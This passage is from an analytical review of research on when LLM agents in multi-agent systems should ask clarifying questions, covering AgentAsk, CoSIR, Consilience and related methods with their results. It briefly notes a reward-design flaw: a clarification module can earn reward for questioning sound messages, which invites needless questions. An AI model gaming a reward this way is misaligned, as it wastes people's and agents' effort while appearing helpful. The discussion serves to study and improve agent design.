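Adding downstream steps lowers the threshold for asking only slightly, and never below 10%, because the reply itself is wrong 10% of the time. But it greatly increases how much a useful question saves. If the chance of guessing wrong is 20%, asking saves 5 in the original case and 45 when eight later steps depend on the answer. With that many dependent steps, making the reply more accurate would help much more than reducing the resources used to ask.

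An answer can become less useful the longer an agent waits to ask for it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* reports that questions about a task's goal lose nearly all their value once the agent has done 10% of the work. Questions about inputs keep their value until about halfway, and asking after the midpoint is worse than never asking. Learning the goal late probably helps less because the agent has to discard or patch what it has already built.

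Waiting can still make sense if the agent has other useful things to do. In a case study from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol must choose the cheapest of four suppliers that can deliver in time, but nobody has told them the deadline. An agent can search six documents for the deadline, ask a person, or calculate the suppliers' costs in the meantime. Several agents share that person's attention, so the system also has to decide which question gets an answer. An orchestrator with many subagents has the same problem, because each question it answers delays the others.

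The same arithmetic helps an agent choose whom to ask. Suppose asking the planner carries a loss of 5 and the planner is wrong 2% of the time, while asking the user carries a loss of 20 and the user is always right. If a mistake adds a loss of 100, the expected loss is 7 for asking the planner and 20 for asking the user. If a mistake adds 1,000, the expected losses are 25 and 20, so the agent should ask the user.

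What the agent asks also matters. In the sales-figure example, the researcher could ask the planner only for the year. With the loss values of the original case, this has an expected loss of 60, since the researcher would still have to guess the currency. Asking for both the year and the currency in one message has an expected loss of 15.

All these calculations need an estimate of q, which overconfident agents set too low. An ordinary agent also lacks the optimization software that Tang and colleagues used to value each missing fact. Developers have therefore tried to take part of the decision away from the working agent, by building questions into the workflow or by having another model decide.

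### Questions built into ChatDev

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) built questions into the workflow of *ChatDev*, their simulated software company. Each subtask has two agents, an instructor and an assistant. Normally the instructor gives an instruction and the assistant responds with a solution. Qian and colleagues noticed that vague instructions often led to incomplete or unusable code, so they added a pattern called communicative dehallucination, in which the two agents briefly swap roles. Before it delivers its solution, the assistant asks for a specific detail, such as the exact name of a software library, and the instructor answers. The agents deal with one issue at a time and use the pattern when completing, reviewing and testing code.

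The researchers measured its effect by removing it. All agents ran on ChatGPT-3.5.

| Measure | With the questions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with no placeholder code | 56% | 47% |
| Programs that compile and run | 88% | 84% |
| Similarity to the requirements (0 to 1) | 0.802 | 0.798 |
| Overall quality (0 to 1) | 0.395 | 0.309 |

Overall quality is the product of the other three measures. Most of its decline comes from programs that the agents left unfinished. Removing the agents' assigned roles lowered quality more, to 0.221.

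Removing the questions for comparison also removes rounds of conversation, so some of the benefit may come from extra work on the code. The instructor also doesn't necessarily know more than the assistant. Its answer may be a new decision, which can help a programmer but can't recover what the user wanted. The pattern is a fixed part of the workflow, so it doesn't help an agent judge whether a particular question is worth asking.

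### AgentAsk's audit and four error types

AgentAsk gives that judgment to a separate model, instead of training the working agents to ask for themselves. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAsk*, began by auditing 824 logs of agent teams. Several annotators labelled the messages between agents and settled their disagreements over several rounds. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators). They sorted the errors into four types:

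| Error type | What goes wrong at the handoff | Share in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | The message contains a wrong value, unit or structure | 36.8% |
| Data gap | The message omits a detail that the next agent needs | 29.1% |
| Referential drift | Agents use the same name or symbol for different things | 27.3% |
| Capability gap | The task has gone to an agent without the right skill | 6.8% |

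Only the data gap is strictly a missing input. Referential drift is a kind of ambiguity, which a question can also settle. In signal corruption, the sender may be confident but wrong, so a question helps only if it makes the sender check.

The shares add up to 100%, so they are percentages of the errors of these four types and don't measure how many failures begin at handoffs. The paper says the four types account for most failures but gives no figure for the rest.

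### A small model at every handoff

AgentAsk's module reads each message before the receiver gets it, along with the user's request or current subgoal, the names of the sender and receiver, and their recent exchange. It then decides whether to ask a question and, if so, which agent to ask and what to say. If it doesn't ask, the message passes through unchanged.

The module's instructions resemble a verbal version of the decision rule. The module picks one error type or "none", and if it asks, it writes a single short question. For a data gap, it should request the smallest missing piece, usually from the sender. For signal corruption, it should point to the exact field that looks wrong. For referential drift, it should offer a clear choice between meanings, and for a capability gap, it should suggest a more suitable agent. It should stay silent if the missing value is obvious or irrelevant,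 or if the next agent can reliably fix the problem without new information.

Formally, training aims for the highest expected success U, while keeping the expected cost C of clarification within a budget B:

maximize E[U] subject to E[C] ≤ B

In the main version, the module is Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. It first learns by imitation, reproducing the labels of a large model. The large model labels each handoff in logs of failed runs with an error type (or "none"), the agent to ask and a question. Lin, Yang and colleagues note that imitation covers only the situations in the logs and can't teach the module when not to ask, so they then train it with reinforcement learning.

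### Rewards for resolving problems and asking little

The second stage uses four rewards:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Resolution | +1 if the module asks and no further question is needed at that handoff, −1 if another is needed, 0 if it stays silent |
| Restraint | −λ · max(k − 1, 0), where k is the number of recent questions |
| Format | A bonus for output in the required form |
| Final result | Proportional to the team's success on the task |

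The final result counts for more as training goes on, so the module first learns mainly to handle single handoffs and later learns which questions help the team finish the task.

If λ were 0.5, a successful question would earn 1 point when it is the only recent one, 0.5 when it is the second and nothing when it is the third, and it would lose half a point when it is the fourth. The penalty depends on how many questions the module has asked, not on how harmful a mistake would be, so it is only a rough substitute for the rule above.

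The resolution reward can also encourage needless questions. An agent can earn the full point by questioning a sound message, because no further question is needed afterwards, but it earns nothing by staying silent. Only the final result and the penalty for frequent questions discourage this.

An experiment with the MasRouter framework on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, shows how much the rewards matter:

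| Training | Tasks solved | Added delay | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 79.0% | – | – |
| All four rewards | 83.6% | 3% | 7.7% |
| Without restraint | 81.3% | 18% | 9.6% |
| Without resolution | 80.1% | 8% | 7.0% |
| Final result only | 79.7% | 23% | 13.2% |

Removing the restraint reward made the system slower and less accurate, so the additional questions evidently did not help. Training on the final result alone nearly eliminated the benefit. A single success or failure at the end gives little information about which of many questions was useful. One exception to the pattern is that the GPTSwarm framework scored about 1 point higher on the same tasks without the resolution reward.

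Lin, Yang and colleagues also compared their training method with two standard ones, GRPO and PPO. GRPO, which they adapted, raised average scores by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. The comparison with PPO is uninformative because all 20 scores listed for it are identical to the scores without any module.

### Accuracy, delay and cost

The researchers trained the module on one framework and then added it to others without changing how their agents were arranged. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and the researchers also tried GPT-5 in its place. The tasks came from two mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH), two programming benchmarks (HumanEval and MBPP) and MMLU, a general knowledge test. The table shows average scores over the five benchmarks.

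| Framework | No module | Small model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTSwarm | 78.5% | 81.8% (+3.32) | 83.0% (+4.58) |
| AFlow | 79.1% | 82.6% (+3.44) | 83.8% (+4.65) |
| MaAS | 80.0% | 83.5% (+3.45) | 84.7% (+4.69) |
| MasRouter | 79.6% | 82.9% (+3.29) | 84.0% (+4.40) |

The small model therefore gained 3.29 to 3.45 points. (The paper gives the MasRouter average as 82.54%, but the five scores average 82.90%, which fits the stated gain.) With a different random seed and more varied sampling, the gains were about 2.8 to 3.3 points.

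According to the paper's abstract, the method brings improvements of up to 4.69% with less than 10% added delay and cost. But the 4.69% improvement came from the GPT-5 version with MaAS, which added 21% to 32% to the running time and 18% to 44% to the cost. The small model added 3.3% to 9.7% to the cost, but its added delay ranged from 3% to 19% and exceeded 10% in 5 of the 15 combinations of framework and benchmark with reported timings.

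### Which errors a question resolves

Lin, Yang and colleagues also classified the errors that the module met on the benchmarks. The share of each error type differs from the audit. Data gaps account for 36.8% of the benchmark errors, the same share that signal corruption had in the audit.

| Error type | Share on the benchmarks | Resolved by the question |
|---|---|---|
| Data gap | 36.8% | 82.5% |
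| Signal corruption | 30.9% | 75.4% |
| Referential drift | 20.7% | 58.3% |
| Capability gap | 11.6% | 49.5% |

Data gaps are the easiest to close, probably because the sender often only has to add a detail. A capability gap may require another agent to redo the work. "Resolved" means that the handoff needed no further clarification, even if the team's final answer was wrong.

The researchers say that improvements were more limited on MATH and MMLU, where referential drift and capability gaps are more common. Their scores don't clearly support the claim of smaller improvements. The small model gained 3.6 to 4.5 points on MATH and 3.9 to 4.2 on MMLU, but only 1.6 to 2.4 on GSM8K. MATH does look worse by the share of wrong answers corrected, at 7% to 9%. On MMLU the share was 21% to 24%, slightly higher than on MBPP.

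### Asking or a second reader

A module that reads every message might help because it asks questions, or because a second model checks the work and notices mistakes. The paper's examples suggest that the second effect is important. In one, a student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. An agent takes a quarter of the whole book and concludes that 50 pages are left. AgentAsk asks whether the quarter refers to the remainder, and the agent corrects its answer to 60.

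The word "remainder" was already in the original problem, so the question added no new information about the task, but it identified the mistake and contained the correction. In another example, a function crashes when its input is an empty string. AgentAsk's question contains the solution, which is to check the length first. The original request already included the empty string as a test case.

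Results with different models in the module offer a further test. The averages below cover GPTSwarm, MaAS and MasRouter on all five benchmarks.

| Model in the module | Training | Average gain in points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 4.6 | 1.8 to 6.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | None | 1.0 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation only | 0.4 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation and reinforcement | 3.4 | 1.6 to 4.5 |
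| Llama 3.2 3B | Imitation and reinforcement | 0.5 | 0.2 to 1.2 |

GPT-4o mini is the most revealing case because the working agents used the same model, so it was no more capable than the agents it questioned. It followed the instructions for asking and gained only about 1 point. GPT-5 gained more than four times as much. It may have asked better questions, but it could also have solved many of the problems itself and put the answers into its questions.

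Reinforcement learning greatly improved one of the two small models, Qwen3-4B, but did little for the other, Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen3-4B's gain therefore did not come just from having a second reader, and Llama's result suggests that a module also has to be good enough at the task to recognize a mistake. The training could have taught a module either to ask for information or to hint at the solution, since it rewards a correct final answer in both cases.

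A better test would have the same model write corrections instead of questions at the same handoffs. Another would replace the questions with a generic request to check the work. The paper reports neither, and it doesn't report how well GPT-5 or Qwen3-4B would do alone on the benchmarks. If GPT-5 could beat the whole team by itself, a developer would have little reason to use it only to ask questions.

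The benchmarks are also a poor test of missing inputs. A mathematics problem normally contains everything needed to solve it, and no agent holds a private fact that another must request. The results therefore show that a trained reader can catch errors between agents with little overhead, but they are weak evidence that it can obtain information the team lacks. In the sales-figure example, AgentAsk could notice that "55 million" has no year or currency, but the planner would still have to supply them.

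The gain may be smaller for current teams. Even with GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, the frameworks solved 91% to 93% of GSM8K and about the same share of HumanEval without the module. Stronger agents make fewer mistakes on such tasks, so a second reader has less to correct.

### Rewriting a failed step as a question

AgentAsk acts before a message arrives, whereas *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) studies runs that have already failed and estimates which errors lead to which others. Its data include 393 recorded conversations labelled with the failure types from MAST, one of which is failure to ask for clarification. To test whether one error causes another, *EDGE* rewrites the step where the earlier error occurred and checks whether the later one goes away.

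When an agent failed to ask, GPT-4o identifies the ambiguity and rewrites the step as a question. The instructions forbid it to invent an answer or to let the agent carry on while merely mentioning the ambiguity. GPT-4o then checks that the rewrite has removed the original error, writes a continuation of the conversation, and judges whether the later error is still there. For an earlier error A and a later error B, the estimated effect is

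Δ = average of (B in the original − B after the rewrite)

where B is 1 if the error is present and 0 if it is absent. If B was present in all ten original runs and in six of the rewritten ones, Δ is 0.4. Hou and colleagues accept a causal link when Δ is above 0.15.

This could in principle show how much damage an unasked question does, which a count of failures can't, but the evidence is thin. The recorded conversations could not be run again, so GPT-4o only simulated what would have happened next. After a rewritten question, it presumably had to make up the reply too. In about 70% of the trials, GPT-4o could not tell what had happened to the later error. The method confirmed 11 of 23 suspected links between errors of all types, and a single usable trial was enough to confirm a link.

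Results from a second dataset, TRAIL, show how much the simulation matters. Hou and colleagues could rerun the agents in TRAIL, and the effect was unclear in only 9.9% of trials. They confirmed 12 of 13 links, but TRAIL's list of errors has no separate category for failing to ask.

The links also help a model find errors in logs, but not yet reliably. On the MAST conversations, they raised GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that are right, from 22.9 to 30.0 out of 100. A developer could use such a system to look for places where a question might have helped, but would still have to check the log. Hou and colleagues have not tested whether inserting the question into a live run would prevent the task from failing.

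## Training and steering agents to request and share information

Developers can train the working agents to exchange missing facts, or steer their discussion with a program that decides who speaks next and for what purpose. AgentAsk instead adds a separate model to ask questions.

An agent that has a missing fact can volunteer it, or the agent that lacks it can ask. Volunteering a useful fact requires working out what the other agent knows and still needs, while asking requires an agent to notice its own gap and, ideally, know who can fill it. In the sales-figure example, the planner would have volunteered "2025, euros" only if it had foreseen that the accounts cover two years and two currencies. The researcher could see this in the accounts, so it was better placed to ask, but agents in HiddenBench had no such sign that they were missing information.

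### A puzzle with four sets of communication rules

*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares volunteering information with asking for it in a logic game called an Einstein puzzle. Two agents on opposite sides of a table have to put four to six objects into four corner bins. Each agent can reach only the two bins on its own side and the middle of the table. A clue might be that two objects belong in the same row. Together the clues allow only one arrangement, but each agent has only some of them and doesn't know which ones its partner has. On each turn, an agent can move an object or, if the rules allow, share a clue or ask about an object.

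In one condition, agents could volunteer clues but not ask for them. In another, they could ask for clues but share them only when asked. A third allowed both volunteering and asking, and a fourth allowed neither, so agents had to guess some positions.

The researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,000 solutions from a planning program, which gave about 10,000 example moves. They included solutions one or two moves longer than necessary because the shortest solutions relied mostly on volunteered clues and contained too few questions. Some versions also learned to write out their reasoning before each move. The table shows success on 300 new games for Llama 3.1 8B, with and without a verifier, a program that screens the agents' moves.

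| What the agents may do | Without verifier | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer and ask | 58.7% | 89.3% |
| Ask only | 56.7% | 82.7% |
| Volunteer only | 37.0% | 65.3% |
| Neither | 38.3% | 54.3% |
| Neither, and no written reasoning | 84.7% | 94.3% |

Without the verifier, asking beat volunteering for all three models, with or without written reasoning. Allowing both beat asking alone in only three of the six combinations of model and reasoning. Llama 3 8B with reasoning solved 52.3% of the games when its agents could only ask, but 29.7% when they could also volunteer information.

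Volunteered clues were often useless. For Llama 3.1 8B with reasoning, 79% of clues were redundant when agents could only volunteer them, and 60% when agents could also ask for clues. When agents shared clues only on request, fewer than 1% were redundant. Needless questions were less common, as 13% to 15% of questions were about an object whose position the agent already knew. Although agents that could both volunteer and ask had learned from examples of each, they shared a clue on about 23% of their turns and asked a question on only about 2%, judging from the error rates.

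The last row of the table shows that agents could do very well without communicating. The game rejects wrong placements, so an agent can keep trying bins until one works. In a further test with 30 people as partners, agents that couldn't communicate succeeded about as often as agents that could both volunteer and ask (91.1% versus 92.2%). However, the agents that couldn't communicate had nearly twice as many placements rejected, and people found them more confusing. Trial and error would work less well in the sales-figure example.

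Teams also did badly when the two agents followed different rules. If one agent could only volunteer clues and the other could only ask for them, clues passed in only one direction, and success fell to 41.0% even with the verifier.

### How much of the gain comes from the verifier's logic

With the verifier, an agent proposes four moves and plays the first one that passes. The verifier rejects impossible moves, repeated clues and placements that conflict with what the agent knows. It also derives new clues. For example, if A and B belong in the same row, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. Using the verifier raised the success rate by 10 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model and the rules.

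Peng and colleagues also tested simpler checks on Llama 3.1 8B agents that could both volunteer information and ask for it. Checking only whether a message was useful raised success from 58.7% to 65.0%, and checking only whether a move was possible raised it to 65.7%. Most of the full verifier's gain, to 89.3%, therefore came from its logical inferences, which do part of the agents' reasoning for them. A developer would have to write new inference rules for each kind of task. The message check is easier to reuse, and it raised success from 37.0% to 46.0% for agents that could only volunteer information. It did not help agents that could only ask, whose messages contained little repetition.

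### CoSIR and the value of a message

The agents in the puzzle learned by imitating a planner. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead. Their method, CoSIR (Collaboration via Surprisal-based Information Rewards), scores each message by how much it helped the team. A fact's value is hard to measure in ordinary conversation, so they built a simple game in which a program can calculate it.

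A team of two to four agents has to choose the best of four options. Each option has ratings of −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes, and the option with the highest total is correct. Each agent sees only some of the ratings. In 45% of the games, the ratings that everyone sees favor a wrong option, as in a hidden profile. Agents write ordinary sentences, and a parser extracts ratings and requests from them. Each listener has a 30% chance of missing a message, so some repetition is useful.

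The program tracks the ratings that each agent has seen or heard. It finds all the complete tables that fit those ratings and calculates in what share of them each option wins. Let P(y* | Kᵢ) be the resulting probability of the correct option y*, given the information Kᵢ of agent i. The team's surprisal is

Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ P(y* | Kᵢ)

An agent whose evidence makes it certain of the correct option adds nothing to Φ, and one that gives that option a probability of 50% adds one bit. The value of a shared rating is how much it lowers Φ.

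For a small example, suppose three agents are comparing only two options, A and B. Agent 1 alone knows one of A's ratings, and the others know everything else. The known ratings give a tie, which the game doesn't allow as a final result, so the missing rating must be +1 or −1, and agents 2 and 3 should give A a 50% chance. The rating is in fact +1, so learning it would raise both probabilities to 100% and lower Φ by 2 bits. CoSIR would score these messages as follows:

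| Message | Score |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 shares the rating | 0.7 × 2 − 0.01 = 1.39 |
| Agent 1 repeats it after both listeners have it | −0.01 |
| Agent 2 invents a rating of −1 | −2 (the lower limit) |
| Agent 2 asks agent 1, who has yet to speak this round | 2 |
| Agent 2 asks again before agent 1 has replied | 0 |
| Agent 2 asks for a rating in its own briefing | −0.10 |

The factor of 0.7 allows for missed messages, and the 0.01 is a small penalty for every statement. A lucky guess earns no information reward because the speaker had no evidence for it. A true rating that temporarily makes the correct option look worse doesn't count against the speaker.

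A question brings no information by itself, so the program scores it as if everyone had heard a truthful reply. An agent loses 0.10 for each turn it takes without replying to an answerable question. In most games, the program also redirects a question from an agent that can't answer it to one that can. This makes it easier for agents to learn to ask questions but gives them little practice in choosing whom to ask.

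To encourage agents to use what other agents tell them, the program also privately prompts each agent to choose an option and give every option's total. One part of the score is the probability that the chosen option is best, given that agent's information. The other is the share of totals the agent calculated correctly from the ratings it has. An agent can therefore score well for a wrong choice if its information favored that option.

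During training, one model plays all the agents. It writes 16 versions of each message from the same point in the conversation, so their scores are comparable. The game then continues with one version picked at random. The scores apply to the relevant parts of a message, so a useful question can earn credit even if the statement before it was repetitive. Untrained models rarely ask useful questions, so the researchers include up to two demonstrations when a question would be the best action.

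### Results outside the rating game

Chen and colleagues trained three small models and tested them on seven other tasks, including HiddenBench, Einstein puzzles, and questions whose evidence is split between agents. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same game and demonstrations but rewarded only the team's final result. The table shows average scores over the seven tasks.

| Model | Before training | Final-result reward | CoSIR |
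|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

CoSIR improved every model's average score on every task, though some gains are smaller than the variation between runs. The average gain is 3.5 to 4.5 points per task. The paper reports improvements of 25 to 32 points because it adds the seven scores together. Qwen3-8B's largest gain was on HiddenBench, where accuracy rose from 64.2% to 75.0%. The final-result reward produced much smaller gains, which suggests that scoring individual messages helps.

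On HiddenBench, agents mentioned more of the private facts they held. The proportion rose from 68.5% to 74.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 24.5% to 33.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 9.9% to 15.3% for Gemma. A fact counts as mentioned only if at least 60% of its important words appear in a message, so the measure may miss paraphrases. Qwen3-8B agents also shared more facts in their first messages, which left teammates more time to use them.

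Evidence that the agents got better at asking is weaker. The researchers did not count requests on the new tasks or train a version without the request reward. The nearest evidence is that, in conversations labelled with the MAST failure types, the share in which an agent proceeded without needed clarification fell from 36.4% to 32.0%. But this could have happened because teammates volunteered facts earlier, leaving less to ask about. The share of conversations with withheld information did not improve (18.5% before and 18.7% after), even though the direct count showed more disclosure.

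In one conversation after training, an agent did make a useful request. The team had to name the Eminem album with vocals by the singer who released *Unapologetic*. The agent that knew the singer was Rihanna said so and added that it still needed to know which Eminem album featured her. A teammate supplied the title. Before training, that teammate had asserted a wrong album without mentioning its evidence. But the researchers selected this example, so it doesn't show that such requests became more common.

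### Rewards that encourage needless questions

An agent rewarded for asking may learn to ask unnecessarily. The resolution reward that Lin and colleagues designed for AgentAsk carries this risk. CoSIR limits the problem by rewarding only requests for information that would help, capping the reward for one question at 2 bits and giving no credit for repeating a pending question. It also reduces the value by 70% if the asker has already received a report of the rating. These rules work because the program has a record of every rating and who has it. Other researchers have tried substitutes for this record, mostly for questions that agents ask users.

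*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) combines two rewards in a method called CIGAsk. The first measures how much the user's reply increases the log-probability that a frozen copy of the model gives to the correct answer. Freezing the copy stops the measure from drifting as the agent learns. The second depends on whether the request was ambiguous. The agent gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request, loses 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one, and gets no bonus for answering a clear request without asking.

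They tested the method on questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o playing the user. The answer score measures how closely an answer's wording matches that of the correct answer.

| Method (Qwen2.5-7B) | Asks about ambiguous requests | Asks about clear requests | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Prompt lets the model choose | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
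| Imitation only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

CIGAsk distinguishes ambiguous requests from clear ones far better than prompting does. But only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so at these rates about 61% of the agent's questions would still concern clear requests. The answer score doesn't penalize these questions, but they would noticeably interrupt an orchestrator with many subagents.

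Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, score agents with a measure that penalizes needless questions. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The measure, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that address a real gap) and recall (the share of gaps that the agent resolves). If an agent resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a version of this measure improved its questions and its task success. Ask-F1 is simpler than the decision rule based on expected loss because it treats every gap as equally important and every question as equally disruptive.

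Other rewards depend on what a question contains. *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives equal weight to whether questions are non-redundant, varied, answerable and relevant to the task. *When and What to Ask* (2026) deducts 2 points for answering before asking the necessary questions, and 0.8 for a question that addresses none of the missing information. These penalties favor asking when the agent is unsure, but an agent still asking on the last turn also loses 2 points.

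### How Consilience keeps a discussion going

A controller can also prompt agents to share information without training them. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for hidden-profile discussions. It looks for signs that the team has not pooled its evidence, then asks an agent to contribute more, without knowing which facts are missing.

After each message, every agent gives a probability for each option. The controller uses these probabilities and the transcript to calculate six measures: uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, new evidence, length, and premature consensus. Their weighted sum is the discussion loss J. New evidence lowers J, and the other five raise it.

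Premature consensus is important for deciding whether to continue. Let p be the average probability of the leading option, and let G, from 0 to 1, measure the new evidence in the last message. Early in the discussion, if p is above 0.7 and G is below 0.3, the measure is

premature consensus = p(1 − G)

Otherwise it is zero. If the agents in the evacuation task give West City an average probability of 0.8 after a message with G = 0.1, the measure is 0.72, which is a reason for the controller to continue even though the team nearly agrees.

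The controller can ask the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading option or explain its view. It can also ask the agent that has spoken least for a new fact or a short statement of its evidence. Babu and colleagues tested four ways to choose between these actions: fixed rules, a small neural network, an LLM, and an LLM that can also call a vote. The fixed rules allow a vote only after a minimum number of rounds, and only if one option is well ahead, disagreement is low and there is no premature consensus. Discussions without a vote end at a fixed stopping condition or round limit.

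### What the conformal guarantee promises

Consilience checks each proposed action with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to set a threshold for new ones. The system tries every available action in a separate copy of the conversation, then measures the proposed action's regret:

regret = J after the proposed action − J after the best action

Suppose J would be 0.30 after a challenge, 0.36 after a request for an explanation, 0.25 after a request for a new fact and 0.27 after a request for a short statement. If the regret threshold is 0.08, the system accepts a proposed challenge, because its regret is 0.05 (0.30 − 0.25). A proposed request for an explanation has a regret of 0.11 (0.36 − 0.25), so the system replaces it with the request for a new fact, which has the lowest J.

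The threshold comes from the controller's regrets in n earlier discussions that reached the same round. The system sorts them and takes the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the accepted chance of exceeding the threshold and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 discussions and α = 0.1, k is 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest regret. The guarantee is that, in a new discussion that reaches this round, the proposed action's regret will be at or below the threshold with a probability of at least 90%.

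This requires the old and new regrets to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The model, prompts, controller and routing must stay the same. Replacing an action in one round can also change later rounds, so exchangeability in those rounds is an extra assumption.

The guarantee applies to each round separately, so in a discussion that always lasts five rounds, the chance that all five proposals stay within their thresholds could be as low as 50%. The guarantee also concerns J rather than the truth, so an action can have zero regret and still lead the team toward a wrong answer.

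The check's practical value is doubtful because the system has to try every action to measure regret, and could then simply choose the one with the lowest J. Trying every action also takes much more computation. With four agents and four actions, a round needs four candidate messages and 16 sets of probabilities, instead of one message and four sets.

### Results on hidden-profile tasks

Babu and colleagues tested Consilience on HiddenBench with 12 models. These are the averages for the fixed rules, which worked best:

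| Condition | Correct team decisions |
|---|---|
| No discussion | 9% |
| Discussion in a fixed speaking order | 27% |
| All facts given to every agent, no discussion | 70% |
| Consilience without the conformal check | 82% |
| Consilience with the conformal check | 83% |

The check made almost no difference to accuracy here, and it changed accuracy by at most about 1 point for the other three controllers. The scores with the check are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests that they cover 45 of the 65 tasks, so the last two rows are not exactly comparable. Even so, the improvement over ordinary discussion doesn't depend on the guarantee.

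Some of the improvement may come from the prompts, which tell every agent to share evidence that matters to the decision. A similar instruction doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy in the earlier HiddenBench trials. The baseline also depends heavily on the setup. Qwen3-8B teams were right 15% of the time in this study's ordinary discussion, but 64% of the time before training in the CoSIR study, which let agents reason at length before their final answers.

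In tests that removed one kind of action at a time, drawing out quiet agents seemed to help most. Average accuracy fell by 4.6 points without requests for a short statement, 3.8 points without requests for new facts, and 1.2 points without challenges. It didn't change without requests to explain disagreements. A general request for evidence can work in these tasks, unlike in Ask2Decide, because the answering agent has only a few private facts and can state them.

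Stopping early lowered the success rate in a further experiment with Qwen3-8B, which picked actions at random from those within the threshold. The two controllers that could call a vote finished in about three to five rounds and succeeded 63% to 65% of the time, compared with about ten rounds and 83% for the two that could not. The conformal check can therefore let a team end its discussion before it has heard the facts it needs.

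### How poor messages affect the listener

More communication helps only if the receiving agent can act on it. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) studies this with a building game in which language models play three directors and a builder. Each director sees one side of a block structure and sends instructions to the builder, which can see the board but not the plan. The builder follows one instruction per turn.

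The researchers classify faulty messages using four principles of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice: be truthful, be relevant, give the right amount of information, and be clear. They argue that false or irrelevant instructions give the listener no valid target, so even a perfect listener can't recover one. Omissions, padding and ambiguity make the target harder to find. They express this as a ratio:

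recoverability = correct facts in the message / all facts that it could mean or that the speaker still needs to convey

If "put the block in the corner" could mean any of four corners, only one reading is correct, so the ratio is 1/4. The planner's request for "the annual sales figure" also had four readings, so it would get the same score.

The experiments partly support this distinction. Builders made more successful moves when directors described a block's color, size and position accurately. Directors whose side was already complete sometimes kept giving instructions, and builders that followed them failed more often. Longer messages were associated with more failures for a GPT-4.1 mini builder but had no significant effect on the more capable GPT-5.4 mini. Putting two instructions in one message made almost no difference for either builder.

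VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that false information does the most harm, followed by irrelevant information, excess length and ambiguity. They rank these faults by statistical significance, which depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the effect, so the ranking is weak evidence about which fault is worst. They also count a builder's request for clarification as a failed move, so some of the recorded failures may be cases where the builder sensibly asked instead of guessing.

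A more capable listener can also make mistakes harder to notice. GPT-5.4 mini turned more of the inaccurate instructions into legal moves, but those moves were no more likely to be correct. The game rejects illegal moves immediately, but a wrong block placed legally stays on the board until an agent notices it.

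## Protocols and instructions that make room for a question

An agent that has learned to ask good questions still needs software that lets it pause its work, reach someone who can answer, and resume with the reply. Subagents in the 2025 version of Anthropic's research system, for example, could not get an answer from the lead agent partway through their work.

### A subagent that can only finish

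*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts and actions of a system in which an orchestrator creates a new subagent for each part of a task. The orchestrator can delegate a subtask or end the task, but it has no action for asking the user a question. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a subagent can run a command or finish with a report. The report contains a status ("done" or "partial"), the completed steps, a list of issues and a short message.

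The list of issues is for failed attempts, such as a command that did not work. A subagent could write a question in the message, but the prompt does not suggest this, and sending the report ends the subagent's run. To answer, the orchestrator has to start another subagent in a new container (an isolated working environment) without the first one's work.

Asking a question is less worthwhile if the subagent must restart afterwards. In the earlier example, where a mistake loses 100 points, asking is the better choice when the chance of guessing wrong exceeds 15%. Deducting another 20 points for repeated work raises that threshold to 35%. A subagent that could pause and keep its work would have reason to ask much more often.

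AOrchestra reduces the need for questions. On Terminal-Bench and GAIA, a set of research questions, the subagent sees the original request as well as its own assignment. In the sales-figure example, the researcher would have known to look for the 2025 figure in euros. A separate model also reviews each subagent's log and lists what remains to be done, so it may reveal a gap even if the subagent doesn't report it.

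The orchestrator can also correct a brief after a failed attempt. One GAIA question asks how many of twelve zodiac figures in a museum exhibition have a visible hand. The orchestrator's first brief suggested the wrong catalogue numbers. The subagent reported that these belonged to unrelated artworks, and the orchestrator told the next subagent not to use them. The system reached the right answer, 11, after ten attempts at a cost of about $3. Retrying worked because the subagents could look up the artworks. It would help less if the missing information were a preference the user had never stated.

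### Task states in the Agent2Agent protocol

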